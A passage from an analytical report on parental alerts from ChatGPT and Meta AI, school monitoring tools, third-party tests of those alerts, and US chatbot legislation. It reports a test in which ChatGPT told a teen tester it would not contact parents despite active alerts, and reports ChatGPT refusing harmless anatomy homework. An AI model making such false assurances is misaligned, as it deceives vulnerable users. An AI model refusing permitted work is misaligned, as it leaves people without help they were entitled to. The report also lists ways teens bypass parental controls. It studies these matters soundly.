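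Police can also respond to something that was never a threat. In 2023 classmates in Tennessee teased a 13-year-old girl by calling her Mexican, and she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

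Monitoring can also reveal a student's sexual orientation or gender identity. In an email about the 2022 survey, the Center for Democracy & Technology reported that 29% of LGBTQ students said this had happened to them or someone they knew. The share of students outed is probably much lower, because thirty classmates can all know the same outed student. The figure fell to 18% in the group's 2024 survey. Gaggle had stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in early 2023, which may have contributed to the drop, though the surveys also cover other companies' products.

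About half of students in the 2022 survey said they weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew they were being monitored. A student in Owasso, Oklahoma, told reporters she had stopped using her school laptop to look up anything personal, even questions about her period. A counselor in Vancouver said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. If the students who most want to hide something are also the quickest to leave the monitored system, the detection rate will fall without anyone at the school noticing.

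Some students use monitoring to ask for help. A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who typed messages knowing that a staff member the student trusted would read them.

### When the danger is at home

Suppose a girl types that her father hits her, and the monitoring software alerts him with a summary of what she wrote. He may punish her, take away her laptop and make her rehearse a harmless explanation before a teacher or social worker can speak to her. After that, she is less likely to tell anyone again.

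An alert about one problem can also reveal something else a student wants to keep private. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. In 2023 the board voted to stop using Gaggle, partly because of the risk of outing students. In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged a gay teenager's diary entry about homophobic parents. Sending the entry home would have revealed what the teenager was afraid to tell them.

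Students from unsafe homes are likely to be overrepresented among correct alerts, because mistreatment at home can be the reason a child is in danger. Suppose that 5% of students live in an unsafe home and that they are four times as likely as other students to be in acute danger. They would then make up about 17% of the students in danger, and a system that always told the parents would send about that share of its correct alerts to unsafe homes.

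School staff, who may know the family, can speak to the child first, call a relative or contact child protection services. New Franklin has considered paying for a version of Bark that shows alerts to parents, but Jackie Starke, who manages the district's technology, is wary because "sometimes parents are the biggest part of the issue". When software sends an alert directly to a parent, nobody decides whether the parent is the right person to tell unless the company adds a step for it.

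A chatbot could check with the child before alerting an adult. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that tells a student it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student confirms a serious problem, the chatbot suggests a hotline, helps the student make a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. A chatbot for home use could also ask which adult it would be safe to tell. Some children would be too frightened to answer honestly, and in an emergency there may be no time to wait.

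## Alerts to parents from ChatGPT and Meta AI, and the tests of them

Unlike most alerts from school monitoring software, ChatGPT's alerts go straight to a parent, who may be the only adult in the child's life to hear that something is wrong. When testers posed as teenagers in crisis, ChatGPT sent few alerts, and one came three days late.

### How an alert reaches a parent

Before a parent can get alerts, the parent and teenager have to link their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, linking turns alerts on by default, and a teenager can link to only one adult at a time. Parents who live apart therefore have to decide which of them will get the alerts. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, and OpenAI notifies the parent.

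OpenAI's software screens the teenager's chats and passes possible emergencies to trained reviewers. If a reviewer finds the messages dangerous, OpenAI alerts the parent, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) explains. At launch, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* told parents to expect alerts hours after a worrying conversation. OpenAI has since committed to sending them in under an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

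Reviewers can remove false alarms, as Gaggle's employees do for schools, but they take time and may dismiss a real case. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would rather alert a parent when there is no real danger than stay silent. A system run on that principle should send many alerts.

The alert is a short message that names the type of concern, such as self-harm, and may list sources of help. It includes none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't give a parent the transcript. The Youth AI Safety Institute received two alerts after ChatGPT for Teens launched, and neither included the time of the conversation.

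Suppose a mother gets such a message on a Thursday morning. Her son may have written about suicide ten minutes ago or on Monday. She should check on him at once either way, but if he says he was joking, she has nothing to compare his answer with. The parents and experts in Yu and colleagues' study wanted an account of what happened, but ChatGPT's alerts include neither that nor how often it had happened before. But leaving out the details protects teenagers' privacy and may make them more willing to link accounts.

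OpenAI advises parents who get an alert to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment, and help the teenager contact a trusted person, a professional or a crisis line. Its help page does not mention phoning the parent or checking that the parent has seen the message. At launch, the company was still working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

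### When the parent may be the danger

The help page also gives no rule for cases in which the linked parent may be the danger. A reviewer who reads that a girl is afraid of her father might decide not to alert him, but the page doesn't state whether reviewers may do so. If the girl has never mentioned her father to ChatGPT, the reviewer has no reason to withhold the alert.

A teenager in an unsafe home has few ways to prevent this. She can refuse the invitation, but her father will know. If she accepts and later unlinks her account, OpenAI notifies him. She also can't add an aunt as a second contact, because each teenager can link to only one adult.

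OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose a friend, relative or other adult to be alerted if they may be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has a week to accept. If the software detects a risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a brief message that links to expert guidance but includes no chat details. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.

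The warning gives adults a chance to speak first. The help page for parents describes no such warning for teenagers, and in one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact the teenager's parents, although the account had a linked parent and alerts were on. A real teenager who confided in ChatGPT after being told this might feel deceived when a parent responded to an alert, and might then confide less in both ChatGPT and the parent.

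### What OpenAI has added since the launch

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Parents with linked accounts can get alerts about self-harm |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI announces age prediction for ChatGPT |
| May 7, 2026 | Adults can begin to nominate a trusted contact |
| July 13, 2026 | OpenAI announces notices to parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity |
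| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for Teens and promises alerts about eating disorders |
| September 10, 2026 | Alerts about eating disorders start |

In an update to *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the German edition of the launch post, OpenAI says its notices about violence are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. These limits should spare many families needless alarm. In OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), Vidhya Ramalingam, who runs the violence-prevention company Moonshot, argues that notifying parents gives families a chance to step in early. But a notice that follows a ban reaches parents only after OpenAI has judged the conduct serious enough to close the account.

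According to OpenAI's help page, the company is also gradually introducing notices at an earlier stage, when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over concerns about violence. The notices cover typed chats but not voice conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company also notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people.

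The alerts about eating disorders started 23 days after OpenAI promised them in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute criticized OpenAI for not telling parents when the announced features went live. A father who linked accounts in August because of his daughter's eating disorder could have wrongly believed for more than three weeks that OpenAI would warn him.

### How ChatGPT decides who is a teenager

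A child who signs up with a false birth date can get an adult account, without teen protections or parental controls. OpenAI tries to identify these children by estimating users' ages. The model described in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) uses how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the owner's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the teen settings. An adult who is given these settings by mistake can remove them by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an age-verification company.

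The institute tested this on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 messages in more than 160 chats, about topics such as middle school homework, locker combinations and the start of puberty. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen settings.

A week may be too short for a model that relies partly on patterns of use over time, and the test doesn't show how many real children the model detects. But it shows how a parent could be misled, since a mother who sees ChatGPT address her son as a 13-year-old could reasonably assume that its protections for 13-year-olds are on.

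Even when ChatGPT correctly estimates that a user is a teenager, parents get no alerts unless the family links accounts. If ChatGPT classifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, even by mistake, it removes the link and the alerts stop, though OpenAI notifies both the teenager and the parent.

### Meta AI's alerts

According to Semafor, Meta announced in July 2026 that it would notify parents if their child discussed self-harm with its chatbot. A parent who gets an alert may also be able to open Meta's list of topics, which has also covered the separate Meta AI app since October. ChatGPT offers no such list, but Meta's topic labels are too broad to add much in an emergency.

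Semafor points out that teenagers have little incentive to enter their real age and connect a parent's account. Few families enrolled in supervision on Instagram, which suggests that this lack of incentive will limit both companies' alerts. The institute tested only ChatGPT's alerts, so its results don't show how reliably Meta's arrive.

### The October 2026 test

The institute published its test of ChatGPT for Teens on October 7, 2026, and rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute gets some of its funding from makers of the products it evaluates. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

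Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account to learn what triggers an alert. They divided the accounts among four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17, of whom one was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or up to an hour for two of the characters. No parent account received an alert, although every conversation included explicit statements about the danger from the first few messages.

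The institute did receive alerts during a much broader test of how ChatGPT answers questions about mental health. Psychiatrists decided in advance which messages should lead ChatGPT to suggest a crisis line or other professional help.

| Accounts | Messages sent | Messages that called for help | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | One conversation each, of up to an hour | At least some in every conversation | 0 | None arrived |
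| One account for a 13-year-old, before the August launch | 990 over several weeks | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days |
| Another account for a 13-year-old, after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Both within an hour |

All 541 messages came from one account, so calculating a detection rate of 0.4% from the two alerts would wrongly treat each message as a separate child. A parent doesn't need 541 alerts. The messages also covered 13 conditions, including psychosis and mania, for which OpenAI doesn't offer alerts. If each account stands for one child, both parents eventually heard about a danger, one of them three hours late, but two children are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

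Neither of the alerts after the launch was repeated, even though the testers kept writing about suicide and disordered eating. A parent who heard nothing more might have assumed that the danger had passed.

### Why the new accounts may have produced no alerts

OpenAI says accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, and others for longer. A company representative told Tech Times UK that the delay comes from identity checks, which prevent OpenAI from connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and that linking is often much faster.

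This is a good reason for a delay, but parents need to know about the delay. OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* did not mention it around the beginning of August, and OpenAI added the warning only after the test. A parent who links accounts because a child is in crisis that evening is the person most likely to depend on alerts during those first three hours.

The delay doesn't explain the lack of alerts from accounts that had been linked for longer. The strength of that evidence depends on how many such accounts there were. If there were six, for example, and OpenAI sent alerts after 40% of such conversations, all six would still produce no alerts about one time in 20. The result would then be strong evidence against the claim that the system catches nearly every explicit disclosure, but not against the claim that it catches a third of them. With 13 usable accounts, even a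 system that caught 20% would produce no alerts only about one time in 18. These calculations assume that the conversations were independent, although testers based all of them on the same four characters.

Some of the missing alerts may not have been failures. Alerts about eating disorders did not exist before September 10, so no earlier conversation about eating could have triggered one. The suicidal character, whose father is abusive, wrote that contacting him would put her in danger. If a reviewer read that and decided not to alert him, they may have been right. The testers could not tell whether the software had missed the conversation or a person had decided against sending an alert.

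The institute went further and concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and mentions suicide for the first time may have no more protection than a new user. But the accounts that produced alerts also differed from the new ones in other ways. They had been in use for weeks and contained hundreds of messages, each of which might have triggered an alert.

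Chance alone could produce much the same pattern. Suppose every message about a crisis has a 1-in-125 chance of leading to an alert, regardless of what came before it. An account that sends 251 such messages would get about two alerts. An account that sends 20 would get none 85% of the time, and 13 such accounts would all get none about 12% of the time. Such a system would be no better for families, but OpenAI would have to fix it by improving detection in general instead of giving more weight to a first disclosure.

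An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Testers could link 60 accounts for a week, use half only for homework and the other half for conversations that gradually darken, and then send the same explicit messages from all 60. If an account's history matters, the second group would trigger more alerts. The testers would also need to give every character a safe home, so that nobody had a reason to withhold an alert.

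An earlier test has the same limitation. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write messages in a child's voice and had people send them from one account linked to a parent's inbox. Alerts arrived for some messages about physical harm, pornography and health, but for none about fraud, hate speech, malware or privacy violations.

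OpenAI had announced alerts only for self-harm at that time, so the lack of alerts in those four areas probably reflects company policy rather than a software fault. The alerts about pornography are harder to explain, and they suggest that parents may sometimes be alerted about subjects they didn't expect. ChatGPT also refused some harmless homework questions, such as ones about anatomy, without alerting parents. Ersoz and colleagues used a single child account, so they couldn't tell whether its history affected the alerts.

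### What ChatGPT tells a teenager in crisis

A teenager whose parent isn't linked or gets no alert may still get help if ChatGPT gives good advice. The institute used 13-year-olds' accounts to send 201 messages that called for professional help, once before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and once after.

| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line | 33% | 23% |
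| A specific type of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A crisis line, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies on suicide and self-harm that named a crisis line fell from 88% to 77%. The institute requires at least 95% for clear disclosures of a crisis because a single miss can be fatal, as Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains. ChatGPT's model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not have caused the decline.

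The increase in the last row is good news for guardians. ChatGPT now nearly always encourages a teenager in crisis to talk to an adult, which requires no linked account and lets the teenager choose whom to tell. But its replies became less urgent, and their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, which could make them hard for a frightened 13-year-old to follow. ChatGPT also stopped asking questions almost entirely. Before the launch, it might ask a teenager with an eating disorder whether she felt faint at that moment, and her answer could have shown that she needed an ambulance.

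Common Sense Media's earlier assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It did not examine alerts to parents, but it helps explain why detection is hard. The chatbots usually responded well to one clear statement about suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations, where symptoms emerged gradually, they missed hints and turned to side issues. A teenager with psychosis, for example, may mention sleeplessness in one message and secret signals in another, and only the combination is alarming.

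The software that selects chats for OpenAI's reviewers may detect trouble better than the chatbots did, and newer models may also have improved. But the October test of alerts used only explicit statements. Teenagers who hint at their trouble are harder to detect, so the alerts would probably work no better for them than they did in the test.

### Controls that teenagers can get around

The same assessment found weaknesses in the controls that parents set in advance. Quiet Hours shut ChatGPT down at the scheduled times, but a teenager could reopen it by changing the device's time zone. During Study Hours, a teenager could sometimes get the answer without deleting the prefix, by pressing a button in the tutoring mode. Outside that mode, ChatGPT showed a reminder about studying responsibly in 91% of homework tests, then completed the assignment every time.

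Testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 messages, both in chats of more than 150 messages. When they sent almost 400 messages in three hours, spread over several chats, they saw none. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who keeps starting new chats might never see any.

A more determined teenager can avoid all of these controls. Experts told Consumer Reports that children can open a second account with another email address, and a parent linked to the first account would get no alert about the second. If the teenager unlinks the first account instead, the parent is notified and can respond.

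The controls can still help despite these weaknesses. A 13-year-old who half wants to go to sleep may welcome a cutoff at ten and never think of changing the time zone. A parent who treats Quiet Hours as a shared habit loses little when a child finds a way around it, but the parent of a child in serious danger can't safely rely on it in the same way.

### Apps that phone the parents

The institute compared ChatGPT with AI mental health apps made for teenagers. When testers disclosed similar crises to those apps, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. A call is harder to miss than an email, and a human caller can answer questions and find out whether the parent is with the child.

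A mention of suicide is easier to interpret in these apps, because users come to discuss their mental health and the mention is less likely to come from a novel or a history essay. But an app designed for mental health is not necessarily safe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes a test of five AI therapy apps with more than 3,100 exchanges, in which one of the most popular apps received the same "unacceptable" rating as ChatGPT.

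OpenAI has far more users, and the institute accepts that the company's alerts may need to work differently. But the number of reviewers needed for a quick response may be manageable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two million teenagers have linked accounts, the software flags 1% of them each month, and each case takes ten minutes. That would be about 670 cases a day, or enough work for 14 reviewers working eight hours each. OpenAI would need more people to cover nights and sudden peaks and to phone parents in several languages. But even ten times as many cases would need a staff in the hundreds at most, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford.

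False alarms would also do more harm by phone. A parent may read a mistaken email calmly the next morning, but a midnight call set off by a daughter's short story could frighten the whole family. OpenAI could reserve calls for the most urgent cases, as Gaggle does with schools.

### What parents do after an alert

The tests can't show whether an alert helps a child, because all the teenagers were invented and the tests stop when a message reaches the parent's inbox. The institute also notes that OpenAI has published no safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check its claims. To judge the alerts, researchers would need to know how many OpenAI has sent, how many concerned a teenager in real danger, and what happened to those teenagers over the following weeks.

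Research outside AI gives some reason to think alerts could be useful. In 2019 Jason Jones and colleagues compared the answers of 5,137 American adolescents, aged 11 to 17, with those of their parents. Half of the parents whose children had thought of killing themselves did not know it. An alert could tell these parents something important that they probably would not have learned by watching their children.

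Parents may then be afraid to raise the subject in case they make it worse. In a randomized trial that Madelyn Gould and colleagues published in 2005, high school students whose questionnaire asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal afterward than students whose questionnaire did not. This supports OpenAI's advice to ask directly about safety, although a questionnaire is less personal than a conversation with a worried parent, and the trial did not test what happens when a parent shouts, cries or takes away the phone.

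The most encouraging evidence about non-expert adults comes from a trial by Cheryl King and colleagues with 448 adolescents who had been in a psychiatric hospital because of suicide risk. Half received the usual treatment. The others also nominated adults they trusted, such as relatives or teachers. Staff taught these adults about warning signs and how to talk with the teenager, then phoned them every week for three months. When the researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years later, 13 adolescents in the usual-treatment group had died, compared with two in the other group.

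The long-term result may overstate the benefit, because there were few deaths, some were from causes other than suicide, and the trial had earlier found little lasting effect on suicidal thoughts. The trial also provided much more support than an alert does. The teenagers chose the adults and were already receiving psychiatric care, and professionals could advise the adults when something went wrong. A parent alerted by ChatGPT gets a brief description of the concern and perhaps a link to a crisis line, and has to decide what to do without such advice.

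## Laws that give parents a supervising role

OpenAI began alerting parents voluntarily, but in September 2026 California passed a law requiring such alerts. Lawmakers elsewhere in the United States are still debating how much to ask of parents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 state chatbot laws in 15 states by August. By November, according to the Forum, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills during the year.

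### What California requires of companies

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs. Under section 22602, a company may not run such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, then repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

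From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports will include how often a chatbot referred someone to a crisis line, but not what happened to that person. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, according to the legislature's summary.

SB 243 gives parents no supervising tasks. Its closest provision requires a notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, but parents may not read it.

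The new law, SB 1119, requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and a company that fails to act can be liable. It also limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to write safety plans, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026. It had passed the state senate 39 to 0, and it amends the same section 22602, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

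The company has a legal duty to send alerts, but an alert helps only if a parent responds well. The duty also does little for a teenager who never linked an account, unless the company has a parent's contact details.

### Bills that depend on a parent's consent or account

Under the CHAT Act, a federal bill, a company would have to verify every user's age, get a parent's consent for a minor's account and link that account to the parent's verified account, according to the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50. The company would also have to notify the parent immediately of any interaction involving suicidal thoughts.

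Sending alerts "immediately" leaves little time for human review, and "any interaction" could include a passing remark. In the invented example of alerts sent after a single mention of self-harm, only 16% concerned a teenager in danger. The bill may also not cover the chatbots that most teenagers use. As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* defines a companion chatbot as one that exists "for the primary purpose of" simulating things like friendship or therapy, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's primary purpose is something else.

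The CHAT Act was still in committee in July 2026, according to the advocacy website Modern Action. That month, senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) says the new bill combines parental safeguards with a ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm or behave romantically with children.

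The CHATBOT Act, a separate bill with a similar name, has gone further. It covers public chatbots that can hold open-ended conversations, so it would include general assistants. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. A teenager could have a separate account, but the company would first have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent, meaning consent that it has some way of confirming came from the parent.

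As introduced, the bill applies the duty concerning younger children only "if the covered entity knows such individual is a child", so the duty's reach depends largely on what counts as knowing. ChatGPT, for example, left the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers on adult settings after they said they were 13.

Under the CHATBOT Act, family accounts would let parents limit hours, turn off notifications and block payments. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) also promises tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand" a child's use "at scale". A teenager without a family account would have to use the most protective settings, much as in Instagram's Teen Accounts. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report on how effective the family account settings are. No company has yet shown how effective its own controls are.

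Many state legislators have proposed a looser form of parental control, in which a parent can waive a child's protection. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker kept by an American consumer group, lists 12 bills that would have shielded minors from manipulative features unless a parent consented to them. By late June 2026, all 12 had failed or been withdrawn by their sponsors. This doesn't show that legislators rejected the idea, because most bills fail. Of about two dozen comparable bills without a parental waiver, only Washington State's had become law by then.

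Parental consent has had more success in laws about app stores. Several states require stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026). Others, including Illinois, require parents only to provide the child's age (Inside Privacy). Parents approve a download before the first conversation, so their consent can't reflect anything that happens later. It also doesn't cover a child who opens the chatbot in a web browser.

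### Bills that bar minors

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require age checks for all chatbot users, including adults. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* (2026), from the senator's office. Companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conversation with minors, or encourage them to commit violence, could face criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offense, according to K-12 Dive.

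Public Citizen's tracker shows that New York has already barred AI companions for minors on social media platforms. A broader bill, S 9051, would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and allow fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The legislature had passed the bill when Tech Times published *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), but the governor had not signed it, so the headline was premature. Gluck and Fryc still listed the bill as unsigned in August.

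| Measure | What the company must do | What a parent must do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Keep a suicide protocol, remind minors to take breaks | Nothing | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Limit minors' hours, alert parents to self-harm | Respond to alerts | Signed September 10, 2026 |
| CHAT Act | Check ages, link accounts, notify parents | Consent, link an account, respond | In a Senate committee; new version introduced July 2026 |
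| CHATBOT Act | Provide family accounts and strict defaults | Consent, and run a family account for a child under 13 | Sent to the full Senate August 5, 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Check all users' ages, keep minors off companions | Nothing | Sent to the full Senate April 30, 2026 |
| New York S 9051 | Keep minors off companions | Nothing | Passed by the legislature June 2026 |

The full Senate does not appear to have voted on any of the three federal bills as of early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will have to start again.

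### The case for parents' authority

Parents differ in how much freedom they give a 15-year-old, and supporters of family accounts think parents should make that decision. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* says the bill would put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge". This makes practical sense, because a girl recovering from an eating disorder and a boy of the same age who is building a robot need different settings, and only someone who knows the child can choose the right ones.

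In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) calls for better parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The foundation is a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. Ambrose argues that bans and age checks repeat approaches that failed with social media and cut children off from useful tools.

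American courts have long protected parents' right to direct their children's upbringing, but that right does not automatically justify a law requiring parental consent. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that a state could require parents' consent before children hear or say things, and pointed out that such laws impose the government's view of what parents ought to want. Courts have since blocked some state social media laws, but Inside Privacy reports that a federal appeals court has cleared the way for Ohio's parental notification law, which a lower court had blocked in 2024.

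The laws also have to establish who the parent is. The CHAT Act would make parents prove they are the child's legal guardian. Critics cited by Tech Policy Press fear that thieves could steal the identity documents companies would collect. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the CHATBOT Act is vague about how a company should confirm the relationship. A grandmother raising a child without formal custody might have no document to show.

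### The case for making the product safe

When Newsom signed California's new laws, he said "parents can't compete" with the engineering and the algorithms. Those who agree with him want chatbots to be safe even for children whose parents do nothing. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, praised SB 243 for this reason. "Finally, there is a law that requires companies to protect their users", she said in a statement from Senator Padilla's office.

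The federal Youth AI Privacy Act follows the same approach. It would limit manipulative design, ban advertising to minors in chatbots and restrict training on their data. Privacy groups praised it for not placing the full burden on parents, according to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on the same day as the CHATBOT Act but removed individuals' right to sue. Enforcement would therefore depend more on public officials.

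Congress is also divided over a general duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In June 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 for a package of online safety measures for children that omits this duty, which senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*).

Low enrollment in Instagram's supervision tools supports this position, because a safeguard built into the product also reaches families who never enroll. But a company can't see what is happening in the home. A duty to prevent harm may also lead it to refuse every difficult question, and the practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study thought such refusals could do harm.

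### The case for the child's privacy

Children have the most to lose from a badly designed monitoring system and almost no say in these bills. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects that companies would have to offer parents a "full record" of a teenager's conversations as part of the consent process. Companies would also have to alert parents when a teenager tried to get around the controls. EFF accepts that some families want close supervision but objects to Congress requiring every company to build one very intrusive version. The committee amended the bill the following week, so the final text may differ.

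The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives this position a wider legal basis. Article 13 protects a child's freedom to seek and receive information, Article 16 prohibits arbitrary interference with a child's privacy, and Article 17 concerns access to information from a variety of sources. Article 5 recognizes parents' guidance but ties it to the child's "evolving capacities", so parents should leave more decisions to a 16-year-old than to an 8-year-old.

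In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the Convention on the Rights of the Child to digital life in its General Comment No. 25. The committee wrote that parents' monitoring should be proportionate, and that badly designed monitoring may stop a child from reaching a helpline or looking up a sensitive subject. It also advised that children should not need a parent's consent to use online counseling. Some teenagers use general chatbots for counseling, although the chatbots are not counseling services, and a consent requirement would stop those whose parents refuse.

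Articles 18 and 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child give parents the main responsibility for a child's upbringing and require governments to protect children from abuse, so the convention does not always favor a child's privacy over parental supervision. An alert about suicide is much easier to defend as proportionate than a full record of every chat. The United States has signed the convention but is the only UN member that has not ratified it, so it doesn't bind Congress or California.

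### The case for exclusion

Supporters of the GUARD Act don't trust companies to make companions safe, and don't expect parents to protect children when companies fail to. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the bill with Hawley, told the Judiciary Committee that he was "done with 'trust us'", according to his office. More than 400 parents wrote to the committee in support of the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, points out that Character.AI was already limiting minors' access.

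A ban doesn't depend on parents paying attention, and it suits a product whose main attraction is also its main danger. If a simulated girlfriend is bad for a 13-year-old, a weekly report to his mother is a poor remedy. But a ban requires reliable age checks, and it may move children to general assistants, where many already talk about their feelings.

EFF objects that the age checks could spread to "nearly every public-facing AI chatbot", including search assistants, which would force adults to hand over identity data and deprive teenagers of tools they use every day. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred minors from any chatbot whose maker couldn't ensure that it wouldn't encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. The Associated Press reported that he had a similar worry, that the bill might lead to a total ban for minors.

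### Why companies support parental approval

OpenAI supported SB 1119, which it said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Meta has argued for years that app stores should ask parents to approve downloads. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has helped write state chatbot laws and that technology companies have sought wording to exempt some of their key products.

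Critics suspect that companies like parental approval because it shifts responsibility to someone else. That is fair for some proposals. When parents must approve a download, the chatbot's maker has to do nothing, and a company required only to offer a tool complies even if nobody uses it. But the criticism fits SB 1119 poorly, because the bill also limits hours, requires safety plans and exposes OpenAI to liability. A company may prefer such a law to a ban, but it still has to carry out most of what the law requires.

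One way to compare these laws is by what they require when a parent never responds. Under SB 243, the company's duties stay the same. Under the CHATBOT Act, a child known to be under 13 would have no access, which is safe if the company knows the child's age and the child can't easily use another service. If a law lets a parent remove a protection with one click, the outcome depends on a parent who may have been distracted when they clicked.

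### Unused controls and liability

No court appears to have reduced or rejected an AI company's liability because a parent failed to use its controls. The early lawsuits could hardly have raised the question. Sewell Setzer died more than a year before Character.AI introduced its weekly email, and Adam Raine died five months before ChatGPT had parental controls, so neither family could have used those tools.

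The closest verdict, against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, was based on product design, so it is not a precedent about parents who ignore a setting.

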